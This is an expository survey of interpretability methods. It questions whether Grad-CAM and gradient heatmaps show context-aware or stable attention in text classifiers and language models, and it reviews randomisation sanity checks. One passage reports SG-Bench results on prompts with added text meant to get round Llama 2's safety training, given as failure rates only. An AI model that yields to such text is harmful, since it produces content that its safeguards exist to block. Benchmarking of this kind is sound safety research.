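A model is context-aware if its treatment of a word depends on the other words present. Researchers who cite a heatmap as evidence of this, or of stable attention, seldom write out the whole argument. Suppose a sentiment classifier reads "The film was not good" and answers "negative", and a Grad-CAM map gives "not" and "good" the strongest colours. Getting from this map to a claim about the model's attention takes three premises:

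1. Measurement: the map shows what the model attends to.
2. Observation: the map highlights sensible words, or it changes with the context, or it stays the same when someone rewords the text.
3. Inference: a model whose map behaves like this has context-aware attention, or stable attention.

A figure can illustrate the observation premise, but the other two need separate support. Imagine a model that gives each word a fixed score, regardless of context, and adds up the scores. Its map would colour "awful" in a bad review, which looks sensible. The map could also change with the context, because the colour scale runs up to the highest score in each sentence. If "dull" scores 0.5 and "awful" scores 1, "dull" gets the full colour in "a dull film" but only half of it in "a dull, awful film". The model still isn't context-aware, because it gives "dull" the same score in both.

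An author can also read any result favourably, calling the attention context-aware if an edit changes the map and stable if it doesn't. To avoid this, the author has to decide beforehand which edits should change the map (such as adding "not") and which shouldn't (such as replacing "film" with "movie").

Each premise calls for its own tests, which later sections describe.

| Test | Premise it addresses |
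|---|---|
| Make the model's weights or training labels random and see whether the map changes | Measurement |
| Remove or replace the coloured words and see whether the prediction changes | Measurement |
| Check whether the effect of one word depends on the others | Inference, for context-awareness |
| Compare the maps of reworded texts with a baseline and with the model's answers | Observation and inference, for stability |

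Even with these tests, a Grad-CAM map would not measure attention weights. Wall and colleagues note, for instance, that the software library pytorch-grad-cam takes a vision transformer's activations from just before a layer's attention step. The map therefore doesn't show how much any token drew on any other in that step.

### Comparing word embeddings on legal sentences

*Towards Grad-CAM Based Explainability in a Legal Text Processing Pipeline* (Górski, Ramakrishna and Nowosielski, 2020) is the fullest attempt to measure context-awareness in text with Grad-CAM. The researchers compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, to see how the choice of embedding affects the way a classifier handles context. Word2vec, an older method, gives each word one list, so "bank" has the same numbers after "river" as after "savings". BERT produces contextual embeddings, so the numbers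 for "bank" differ between the two.

They trained a convolutional classifier on each of seven embeddings. The classifier has one convolutional layer, followed by average pooling and fully connected layers. Grad-CAM then scores each token for a class, usually the predicted one. This architecture suits Grad-CAM fairly well. If the pooling averages over the whole sentence, Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging the gradients, as in networks built for CAM.

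One dataset contains sentences from 50 decisions of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals on disability claims for post-traumatic stress disorder. The classifier labels each sentence's role in the decision as finding, evidence, reasoning, legal rule, citation or other. The other dataset contains sentences from court decisions, sorted into four levels by how useful they are for interpreting one provision of US federal law. Górski and colleagues report heatmap results only for the veterans' dataset because the results for the other dataset were similar.

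They show two maps. In a correctly classified evidence sentence, the strongest colour is on "medical records", which fits the dataset's definition of evidence. In a misclassified sentence, which the researchers also found hard to classify, no words stand out. They did not analyse such pictures in detail and relied instead on two metrics. The share of coloured words in a map $v$ with $n$ tokens is

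$$F(v,t) = \frac{\text{number of tokens with } v_i > t\cdot \max_j v_j}{n}$$

where $t$ is a threshold relative to the map's highest score. The overlap between two maps of the same sentence, from classifiers with different embeddings, is

$$I(v_1,v_2,t_1,t_2) = \frac{|S_1\cap S_2|}{|S_1\cup S_2|}$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sets of tokens above each map's threshold. Suppose the scores for five words are 1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. At a threshold of 0.15 the map colours the first three, so the share is 0.6. At 0.5 it colours only two, and the share is 0.4. If another classifier's map colours the second, third and fourth words at 0.15, the two maps have two coloured words in common out of four, an overlap of 0.5.

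The table gives the average shares on the veterans' dataset, along with each classifier's accuracy. CourtListener is a database of US court decisions, Law2vec is a set of word2vec embeddings trained on legal texts, and DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT.

| Embedding | Contextual | Share at 0.15 | Share at 0.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (GoogleNews) | No | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
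| Law2vec | No | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| word2vec (CourtListener, 200 numbers per word) | No | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| word2vec (CourtListener, 768 numbers per word) | No | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| BERT | Yes | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| DistilBERT | Yes | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| DistilBERT (CourtListener) | Yes | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

Górski and colleagues concluded that a classifier tends to use a larger part of the sentence with DistilBERT than with word2vec or Law2vec. They added that the metrics and pictures give "a peek into the complexity of context handling aspects" of a language model.

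The shares do not separate contextual embeddings from the others. At the 0.15 threshold, BERT and one of the word2vec models both have a share of 0.48. DistilBERT has 0.67, which is further from BERT's share than that of any word2vec embedding, even though BERT and DistilBERT are closely related and about equally accurate. The ranking also depends on the threshold. DistilBERT has a higher share than Law2vec at 0.15 but a lower one at 0.5, where BERT has the lowest share of all.

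The share also can't be used to identify a good classifier. The DistilBERT model that the researchers trained on court decisions reached an accuracy of only 0.42, yet at a threshold of 0.15 its share is almost the same as BERT's. DistilBERT's share barely falls as the threshold rises, and the standard deviation between sentences is 0.39. A mixture of almost fully coloured and almost blank maps would produce numbers like these, so few of its maps may have a share near the average of 0.47.

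### What a share of coloured words leaves out

Even if the heatmaps had separated BERT from word2vec embeddings more cleanly, they would not have measured context-awareness. A BERT vector at one position already carries information from other words. In "she sat on the river bank", the vector for "bank" may contain enough information about "river" that the classifier needs no other vector. The heatmap would then colour only one word, so the share of coloured words would be low although the prediction depended on context. If a classifier instead added up fixed scores for separate word2vec vectors, the heatmap could colour every word, a share of 1, although the classifier used no context.

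Attention isn't necessarily more context-aware when a heatmap highlights a larger share of the text, or less so when it highlights a smaller share. If the map is accurate, a larger share means that the classifier drew on more positions, but it doesn't show how many words influenced the vectors at those positions or whether the words affected one another.

The units also differ, because the BERT-type classifiers received BERT's tokens, including its special ones, which slightly improved accuracy. A sentence can therefore have more units with BERT than with word2vec, and a word that BERT splits into four pieces can count as up to four coloured units.

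The "attention" in the study also belongs to the convolutional neural network (CNN) classifier. Górski and colleagues write of "CNN network attention spread", which is accurate as long as "attention" means what the classifier relies on. BERT's attention weights help produce the vectors but don't appear in the Grad-CAM calculation, so different attention weights that produced the same vectors would give the same map.

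The overlap scores have similar problems. At a threshold of 0.15, the maps for Law2vec and the 200-dimensional CourtListener embedding overlap by 0.65, while three pairs that combine a word2vec-type embedding with BERT or DistilBERT overlap by 0.44 to 0.51. Górski and colleagues attribute the high score to the two embeddings being of the same type. However, both were also trained on legal texts and have the same vector length, and the comparison includes no pair of contextual embeddings. It also has no baseline for how much two half-coloured maps would overlap by chance.

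### Keeping only the coloured words

Górski and colleagues came closer to testing the maps when they used them to shorten the input. They added the words above the 0.15 threshold in each training sentence to a white list, and at test time they passed the classifier only words on that list. Accuracy was the same as with full sentences, at 0.70 with GoogleNews word2vec and 0.85 with DistilBERT.

This addresses the measurement premise by checking whether the classifier can do without words that the maps left uncoloured. The check is lenient, though, because a word that even one training map coloured is kept wherever it appears in the test sentences. In the researchers' example, "However, this evidence does not make it clear and unmistakable" loses only the word "unmistakable".

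The list also tends to remove rare words, whether or not the maps are accurate, because a word has more chances to get on the list if it appears in more training sentences, and no chance if it appears in none. A list of the most common training words might have preserved accuracy equally well. Comparing the two lists at the same length would show whether Grad-CAM added anything. Górski and colleagues did not report that comparison or how many words the list removed, and they called for a more systematic analysis.

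### "Attention by gradient"

Some researchers who work on large language models use the word "attention" for a simpler measure. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied how language models respond to prompts whose instructions have been altered with typos, synonyms, irrelevant additions or sentences translated from other languages. Across 13 datasets, the two methods that replaced words cut performance by an average of 31% and 33%. To explain the errors, the researchers coloured each word by a score they call "attention by gradient".

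The calculation starts from the loss $\mathcal L$, a number that is large when the model gives the correct answer $y$ a low probability. For each word $w$, it adds up the gradients of the loss with respect to the vectors of the word's tokens, takes the length of the result, and rescales the lengths to run from 0 to 1 within the input:

$$g_w = \sum_{i\in w}\frac{\partial \mathcal L(f(x),y)}{\partial t_i}, \qquad s_w = \frac{\lVert g_w\rVert_2-\min_u \lVert g_u\rVert_2}{\max_u \lVert g_u\rVert_2-\min_u \lVert g_u\rVert_2}$$

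Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for input $x$, $t_i$ is the vector of token $i$, and $u$ runs over all words in the input. The formula contains neither attention weights nor the activations that Grad-CAM multiplies by gradients. It measures what Bastings and Filippova call sensitivity. Because a length is never negative, the formula can't distinguish a word that supports the correct answer from one that counts against it.

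Zhu and colleagues concluded that models attend to key terms in clean prompts and that altered prompts divert this attention. In one example, the strongest colour moves from "awful" in the review to "Qetermine", a misspelling of "determine" in the instruction. In another, colour shifts from "good" to a random string of letters and digits.

The formula may contribute to this pattern. A tokenizer is likely to split a misspelling or a random string into several tokens. If their gradients point in similar directions, a word with three tokens gets about three times the score it would get with one, but gradients that point in opposite directions cancel out. The colour of "Qetermine" may partly reflect how the tokenizer splits it.

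The rescaling also hides a difference in gradient size between right and wrong answers. With two possible answers and the usual loss, the gradient is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. This probability is 0.01 when the model is right with 99% confidence and 0.99 when it is wrong with the same confidence. The gradients can therefore be about a hundred times smaller for the clean prompt, but both maps use the full colour scale.

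The choice of examples is a more basic problem. The researchers generated 4,788 altered prompts using seven kinds of attack, but the main figure shows only one clean and one altered prompt for each kind it covers. They chose cases in which the model answered the clean prompt correctly and the altered one incorrectly. Without maps of altered prompts that the model still answered correctly, readers can't tell whether the shift in colour is specific to errors.

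In the paper's appendix, Zhu and colleagues describe cases in which the altered prompt led to the right answer and the clean one did not. Adding the irrelevant phrase "and true is true" strengthened the colour on the correct label in the instruction, while the important words "minnow" and "duck" stayed coloured. They interpret this as sharper focus, but in the main text they say that concentrating on both the relevant words and the added material makes a model more vulnerable. An explanation that fits both outcomes needs a way to predict from the map alone which one will occur.

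Zhu and colleagues also computed "attention by deletion", the absolute change in the loss after removing a word. Because this method actually removes the word, it is closer to a test of the measurement premise. They state that the two methods gave similar results, but they don't quantify the agreement and show only the gradient maps.

### From robustness to safety

In *RoCoIns*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) rewrote instructions as pseudo-code resembling a Python class and included examples of altered text in the prompt. Together, these changes lowered the rate at which altered inputs fooled GPT-3.5 Turbo by 5.66 percentage points. The researchers used gradient maps to explain this improvement. They could not compute gradients for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is available only through an online service, so they drew the maps from two much smaller models, T5 and CodeT5.

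The maps compare CodeT5, given code-style instructions, with T5, given ordinary instructions, on a sentence about battery life and an altered version of it. In the original sentence, the strongest colour is on "long" for both models. In the altered version, it is on "short battery life" for CodeT5 and on irrelevant words such as "the" for T5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that writing instructions as code may direct a model towards the words that matter.

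That conclusion is cautious, but the comparison changes both the model and the instruction, so either could explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues also average the gradient over the entries of a token's vector, whereas *PromptRobust* uses the gradient's length. A gradient of (3, −3) has a length of about 4.2 but an average of 0, so a token that strongly affects the loss could look irrelevant.

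*SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) applied the *PromptRobust* approach to safety. It takes 1,442 harmful requests and tests whether models still respond safely when a request comes with other text or as part of a different task. Llama 2 7B Chat failed on 0.28% of the plain requests and 11.75% of those with added text meant to get round its safety training. In heatmaps from this model, the colour moved from the request to the surrounding text. Mou and colleagues concluded that this shift in attention was the main reason safe behaviour did not carry over to other prompts.

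The failure rates are good evidence that the surrounding text matters, but the maps are much weaker evidence of why it matters. The model still responded safely to about 88% of the requests with added text. If the colours shift just as much in those cases, the shift can't explain the failures. Mou and colleagues show example maps but do not measure the shift across the benchmark.

Some of the shift may also come from the colour scale. Suppose the words of a request have gradient lengths of 2, 1 and 0. Dividing by the largest length gives scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. If the added text contains a word with a length of 8, those scores drop to 0.25, 0.125 and 0, even if the gradients of the original words haven't changed. Comparing the unscaled lengths would separate this effect from a real loss of sensitivity to the request.

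The heatmap can also depend on which reply is used to compute the gradient. Mou and colleagues took the gradient of the loss for a reply that another model, Claude 3, had given to the plain request. When Llama 2 responds differently, the map shows sensitivity for a reply Llama 2 did not give. A map for its actual reply could look different, and would be more relevant to why Llama 2 gave it.

### Choosing which layers to show

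Grad-CAM users can choose which layer's activations to use, a choice that "attention by gradient" does not offer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain their choice unusually clearly in *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*. They tested models that process images and text on pictures in which elements of a scene form a hidden word. In the type of picture where scene elements only suggest the letters, people identified almost 96% of the words and Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified 0.5%. After the researchers trained its image encoder on such pictures, the model identified 89%.

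They then drew Grad-CAM maps from the image encoder before and after training. The maps from the highest layers were nearly uniform, entirely red and hard to interpret, so the researchers showed layers 0, 10 and 20 instead. In these maps, they observed that training mainly strengthened the early layers and widened their "attention" from local details to the whole scene.

Li and colleagues explain in their appendix why they left out uninformative heatmaps. The decision is understandable, but it affects the argument, because a uniform map might mean either that the method fails at that layer or that the evidence there is spread over the whole image. Anyone who assumes the method failed and shows only layers with a clear pattern is selecting results that suit the observation premise. A single model has well over 100 possible maps, so some are likely to show clear patterns.

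Li and colleagues also trained the early, middle and late parts of the encoder, each alone, which provides better evidence than the maps. Training the early part worked nearly as well as training the whole encoder and much better than training either of the other parts. For pictures in which objects directly spelled out the word, which part they trained made little difference, and the maps had shown no clear change either. This supports the view that early layers matter for the harder pictures. It does not establish that attention in those layers became more global, because better detection of edges or contrast, for example, could also have improved the results.

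### "Context-aware" and "stable" as descriptions of the map

Recent papers also apply these terms to explanation methods, which can make a claim about the method look like a claim about the model. *Explainable AI* (2026) introduces "Context-Aware Layer-wise Integrated Gradients" and tests it on BERT classifiers, among others. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the actual one. The new version computes them in every transformer block and combines them with gradients on attention weights to produce "context-sensitive attribution maps". A method can take context into account in this way even if the model it explains makes little use of context.

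*Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for stability in a model that processes images and text. Each token's weight is calculated by multiplying its activations by their gradients and setting negative results to zero. If no input value changes by more than $\varepsilon$, a token's normalised weight changes by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. This is useful for small changes to pixels, but the result doesn't carry over to text, because rewording a sentence replaces whole tokens and the vectors of two synonyms can be far apart.

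Even a perfectly stable map may be uninformative. For example, a method that always coloured the first word of a sentence would be stable under most rewordings. *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) points out that stability does not guarantee a faithful map. In the original Grad-CAM paper's "airliner" example, the maps for the dog and the cat stayed in place while the model's answer changed completely.

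Unstable maps are ambiguous in the same way. According to *TextCAM* (2025), the channel weights from Grad-CAM-style methods can be less stable in some transformers because the layers mix tokens and change the attention weights. Han, Lee and Lee (2025) found in *Contrast-CAT* that features irrelevant to the class can distort activation-based maps for text classifiers. A map may therefore change after a rewording because these features changed, even though the evidence for the class stayed the same.

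The word "attention" is used just as broadly. In *VISTA*, Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026) present token scores as attention visualisation, although they compute them by altering the input, without using attention weights or gradients. "Attention" findings from two papers may therefore describe different quantities.

### Using a map to choose what to test

Heatmaps are still a quick way to find something worth testing. A long prompt may contain hundreds of words, and removing each one in turn means running the model hundreds of times. A heatmap takes one backward pass and can help pick the ten words to remove first. If some of them are poor choices, only a few runs are wasted.

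In the original Grad-CAM paper, the heatmap of a doctor and nurse classifier was useful because it suggested that the classifier relied on gender, which the researchers then checked by balancing the training data. In text, strong colour on a court's name in the heatmap of a legal argument classifier would be a similar warning that the classifier may rely on the name. A researcher could test this by replacing only the court's name with another court's in many sentences and counting how often the prediction changes. They could then replace uncoloured words of the same kind for comparison.

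The maps in the robustness papers also suggest direct experiments. To test whether "Qetermine" caused an error, a researcher could correct that typo and keep the others, then correct a different typo and keep "Qetermine". Maps may also help to find difficult inputs. Górski and colleagues show a misclassified sentence with no strongly coloured words, so errors may be more common when the map is flat. Anyone with a labelled test set can check this by comparing error rates for flat and concentrated maps.

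*SurgXBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that interpret images of surgery, calls its Grad-CAM analysis of one such model a "soft interpretability measure". It says the maps may indicate where a model focuses while generating text, but do not fully capture the reasoning behind the output. The benchmark therefore adds a separate causal analysis of how visual attention patterns influence the text.

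## Checking that the map depends on what the model learned

A heatmap that measures something in a model has to depend on that model. Looking sensible is not enough to show this, because colouring the longest words in every sentence would often produce sensible-looking heatmaps without running a classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this dependence. Both recompute the map for a network that has the same design but has not learned the task, and check how much the map changes.

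### The two randomisation tests

One test replaces the trained weights with random ones. In cascading randomisation, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers one after another from the top down, recomputing the map after each, until no trained weights were left. They also randomised single layers, keeping the others as trained, to find out how much the map depends on each layer.

In the other test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of them. The network can only do this by memorising, and it does no better than guessing on new pictures. The researchers compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If training on randomly assigned diagnoses left the map of a CT scan unchanged, the map could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

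The weight test randomised Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps. It also used small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The label test used only these small networks.

The researchers measured similarity mainly with Spearman's rank correlation, which is about 0 if two maps rank the pixels in unrelated orders. They computed it on both the signed scores and their absolute values. For ImageNet they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch, and a measure that compares the directions of edges. As a baseline, they compared random noise with gradient-based maps of 50 images, and every measure averaged within 0.005 of zero.

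### What passed and what failed

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The maps from the two failing methods hardly changed, however many layers the researchers randomised. For a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map with trained weights as with random ones.

Guided Grad-CAM's failure is not surprising, because it takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation. The failure affects the original evidence for Grad-CAM, because the maps that helped online workers in the 2016 studies were Guided Grad-CAM maps, not the kind that later passed this check.

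Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. Their signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the correlation of absolute values stayed high, and the bird from the photograph was still visible in the maps. Both methods multiply by the input, so a black pixel with value 0 scores 0 whatever the gradient is (for integrated gradients, if the baseline is also black). The outline in the map can therefore come from the photograph alone.

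Grad-CAM passed less clearly on SSIM with Inception v3, where its maps before and after randomisation were among the most similar, together with those of the two guided methods. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reports a problem with Grad-CAM's resolution in these checks. Stretching a small grid to the size of a photograph produces smooth areas, which may look alike patch by patch even if the maps highlight different objects. Text maps usually have one score per token and no stretching, so this problem shouldn't affect them.

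### Why passing is not enough

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the two checks as necessary but not sufficient. A method that gave every word a new random score would pass both, since its maps before and after randomisation would be unrelated. A method that ranked the words in exactly the wrong order would also pass both, provided the order depended on the trained weights.

A researcher can also modify a method so that it passes the check. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, computed gradient × input for every class and kept a pixel's positive score only if it was the highest of any class, and a negative score only if it was the lowest. In a random network with $k$ classes, each class is equally likely to have the highest or lowest score at a pixel, so the map loses about $1-1/k$ of its pixels. With 1,000 classes, it becomes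 almost blank and looks nothing like the original.

The competition step is well motivated because it removes pixels that support many classes at once. But the method passes the test largely because of how this step behaves in a random network, so passing doesn't establish that the trained network relies on the remaining pixels. The effect would also be much weaker for a sentiment classifier with two classes, where the competition would leave about half of the words.

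Górski and colleagues cite the 2018 result to support using Grad-CAM on legal sentences. However, the 2018 experiments tested one way of calculating the map, on image networks. Text versions of Grad-CAM often calculate it differently, so each version needs its own test.

Even on images, the result for one network may not hold for another. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested four saliency methods on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They gave higher scores to methods whose maps changed more under randomisation. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, two scored 5 and the two based on guided backpropagation scored 1.

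Part of the explanation is that guided backpropagation differs from plain gradients only at ReLU steps. EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two methods give the same map for that model. The ratings are subjective and based on 15 detections per combination, but this explanation doesn't depend on them.

### The dispute over the tests

In an MNIST picture, the digit is the only thing there is to highlight. A random network may respond to it simply because the rest of the picture is blank, and a trained network should highlight it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps in such a case say nothing about the saliency method. They express the effect of training on the map of an image $x$ as an average over tasks:

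$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x;M_t) - S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(t\mid x)$$

Here $S$ is the map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The 2018 tests used only ordinary tasks, where the difference can be small even if the method is sensitive to the model.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore made tasks in which a trained network should highlight different parts of the image than a random network. In one, the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks. For example, its maps highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one.

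The evidence is a set of example maps for two methods, neither of which is Grad-CAM. They are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model, but they don't make its maps of ordinary photographs any more informative. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, similarly concludes that a failed test applies to a combination of method, network and task.

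Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the similarity measure. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so plain gradient maps have an advantage in the test that has nothing to do with explaining the model. In the researchers' experiments with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients under randomisation but better when they blurred the highlighted patches and measured the change in the output.

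They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layers, trained or random, can make the output depend on it. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of activations in a ReLU network is at least ten times as strong as another of the same size. By the researchers' formula, the chance that random weights let the weaker group overtake a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3% for a single neuron.

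Skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should not have changed much. Transformers have skip connections around every attention and feed-forward step. Randomising a single layer of BERT is therefore a weak test, and a map that stays similar afterwards has not necessarily failed it.

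Part of the 2018 finding still holds. A network that has learned nothing can produce a convincing heatmap, so a convincing heatmap is not evidence that the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld, and Binder and colleagues, also accept that a map has to depend on the model it explains. But it isn't sound to rank methods by how much their maps change, or to reject a method for every purpose because it failed on one task.

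Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect. Even this limited use can expose a clear failure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which uses the test as one diagnostic among several, found that maps from a method called SplitLRP had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after randomisation.

### Randomisation tests on text models

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, trained BERT to classify film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. They then randomised the model from the classifier downwards, with ten random draws at each step, and computed integrated gradients each time. The median rank correlation with the original map was close to zero, and so was the median cosine similarity, which compares the scores themselves.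 A model trained on shuffled labels also gave a visibly different map.

On images, the same method had kept the object's outline. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute the difference to how each kind of map is scored. A word's score is a sum over all the entries of its embedding, and positive and negative values largely cancel out, so little of the input's structure remains.

Median rank correlations of zero are less conclusive than they seem, because the individual correlations varied more than they did for images. The published example is a six-word sentence, "it is such a fantastic movie", and with so few words, unrelated maps often have a high positive or negative correlation by chance.

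Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, found much less change. They trained classifiers on four datasets (financial headlines, SST-2, longer film reviews and short biographies) with four BERT-type encoders, giving 16 combinations. For each combination, they trained a second model from a different random start and made an "untrained" model by randomising the layers above the encoder. They then compared the top quarter of tokens in up to 1,000 test texts, using the same overlap measure as Górski and colleagues.

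| Method | Two trained models | Trained and "untrained" model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP (estimates from removing many sets of words) | 65% | 29% |

Two random quarters of a long text would overlap by about 14%. For plain gradients, replacing the classifier with a random one made no more difference than retraining it. Only KernelSHAP clearly separated the two cases.

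The "untrained" models kept their trained encoders. Their accuracies on SST-2 were 0.21, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.80, whereas guessing would give about 0.5. A two-class model with an accuracy of 0.21 would reach 0.79 with its labels swapped, so the random layers still separated positive from negative sentences quite well. A faithful map should therefore show some of the overlap.

The scoring methods also differ. Zafar and colleagues used the length of each token's gradient vector, which has no sign, while Kokhlikyan and colleagues added up signed values. As in the 2018 experiments, a map may keep its pattern of large and small scores even if its signs become random.

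Other text results are closer to chance. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023), four models given extra training to improve their explanations overlapped with one another by 0.41 to 0.56, and with a model whose top layers were random by only 0.12 to 0.28. Under the ordinary training used for comparison, trained models overlapped with one another by 0.33 to 0.44 and with the random one by 0.16 to 0.27.

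The size of the highlighted unit can also matter. When *More Than Words* (2021) used SHAP to score whole sentences instead of tokens, the overlap between trained and untrained models fell in 10 of 12 cases. But texts have few sentences, so low overlaps can easily arise by chance. If two maps each highlight two random sentences in a text of eight, they share none more than half the time.

None of these studies tested a text version of Grad-CAM, and there doesn't seem to be a published randomisation test of one. Anyone who relies on such a map will probably have to run the test themselves.

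### Running the test on a text classifier

The researcher should fix every setting used to compute the map beforehand, including the layer, the score and the treatment of word pieces. The class must also stay the same across models. If the trained model predicts "negative", the maps of all comparison models should be computed for "negative", whatever those models predict.

It is useful to have several comparison models, because they differ in how much training they keep.

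| Comparison model | What it keeps | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trained encoder with a random classifier | Nearly everything | Whether the map depends on the final decision |
| Original pre-trained encoder with a random classifier | General knowledge of language | Whether the map depends on training for this task |
| All weights random, including embeddings | Only the architecture and tokenizer | Whether the map depends on any learning |
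| Model trained on shuffled labels | Knowledge of language and memorised examples | Whether the map depends on the real link between texts and labels |
| Second normally trained model | Everything, from a different random start | How similar the maps of two good models are |

To locate a problem, the researcher can also randomise BERT in a cascade, starting with the classifier and moving down from layer 12 to layer 1 and then the embeddings. A Grad-CAM map taken at layer 8 multiplies that layer's activations by gradients. Randomising layers 9 to 12 changes the gradients but not the activations, so the map may keep much of its pattern. The test covers both only if the cascade continues through layer 8 and below.

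Ten random draws per step, the number Kokhlikyan and colleagues used, is a reasonable minimum because a single draw can be unusual. In one of the 16 combinations that Zafar and colleagues tested, the KernelSHAP overlap was 85%, compared with at most 45% in the others. The random model in the 85% case appears to have predicted the same class for every text.

Each draw of random weights needs several hundred texts or more. The rank correlation of two unrelated maps of an $n$-word sentence has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, or about 0.23 for 20 words, so a single sentence isn't enough to tell whether two maps are related. Using more sentences doesn't remove the need for more draws, because all the sentences in one draw share the same random weights.

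Spearman's correlation suits most text maps, but the researcher should compute it before the ReLU, which turns all negative scores into ties, and should leave out padding and special tokens. If a text has 20 words with positive scores and 108 padding positions with a score of zero, two maps that rank the 20 words in unrelated ways still have a correlation of about 0.99.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026) addresses a similar problem in models of the Earth's climate and weather systems, where most scores are almost zero, by using Pearson's and Kendall's correlations instead. It also compares each map with the input. For text, the equivalent is to correlate the scores with word length, word frequency and position in the sentence. A high correlation with frequency in both the trained and the random model would explain a suspicious similarity between their maps.

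Averaging the rank correlation over random draws of the classifier can hide a failure, because correlations of opposite sign cancel. In the earlier three-token example, the channel weights 0.3 and 0.1 gave "not", "good" and "film" Grad-CAM scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1. If a random classifier changes the weights to −0.3 and −0.1, the scores before the ReLU become −0.4, −0.6 and −0.1, and their rank correlation with the original scores is −1. If half of the draws give 1 and half give −1, the average is 0, even though the map's pattern has changed only in sign. The researcher should therefore report the correlation for each draw, or also average the absolute values and compare that average with its chance level.

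There is no standard threshold for failure. It is sensible to compare the result with two reference values, the similarity between two normally trained models and the similarity after shuffling the scores among the words of each text. Suppose the average correlation is 0.60 for two trained models and 0.00 for shuffled scores. The map fails if the result for fully random models is 0.58, and passes if it is 0.03 and the individual draws are also close to zero. A result of 0.30 means that part of the map comes from the text or the architecture, and the researcher should find out which part before interpreting the colours. If the correlation for two trained models is only 0.05, the test can't distinguish a trained model from a random one, and the map is too unstable to describe what training on this task produces.

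The choice of texts can make the test stricter. In a short review, the map may highlight "awful" for any model with pre-trained embeddings. A researcher could follow the espresso and baboon design by joining two reviews and training the classifier to predict only the sentiment of the first. A map that depends on this training should highlight mainly the first review, while one that only picks out emotional words would highlight both.

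### Shifting the input without changing the prediction

A map can depend on the trained weights and still change for reasons that have no effect on the prediction. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested for this by adding a constant $m$ to every input and cancelling it inside the network. A neuron in the first layer computes $w^T x + b$, where $b$ is a constant called the bias. Replacing the bias by $b - w^T m$ gives

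$$w^T(x+m) + b - w^T m = w^T x + b$$

so the two networks have the same activations, gradients and predictions. With $w=2$, $b=1$ and $x=0.5$, the neuron's value is 2. If $m=-1$, the input becomes −0.5, the bias becomes 3, and the value is still 2. The gradient of this value is 2 in both networks, but gradient × input changes from 1 to −1.

The researchers did this with an MNIST network by moving the pixel values from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, while gradient × input did not. Integrated gradients gave the same maps when the baseline was a black image, because black moved along with the other pixels, but different maps when the baseline was zeros. When the constant added to the pixels was a chequered pattern, the pattern showed up in the maps for all the baselines they tried. Guided backpropagation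 passed the shift test although it had failed the randomisation tests, so the two kinds of test detect different faults.

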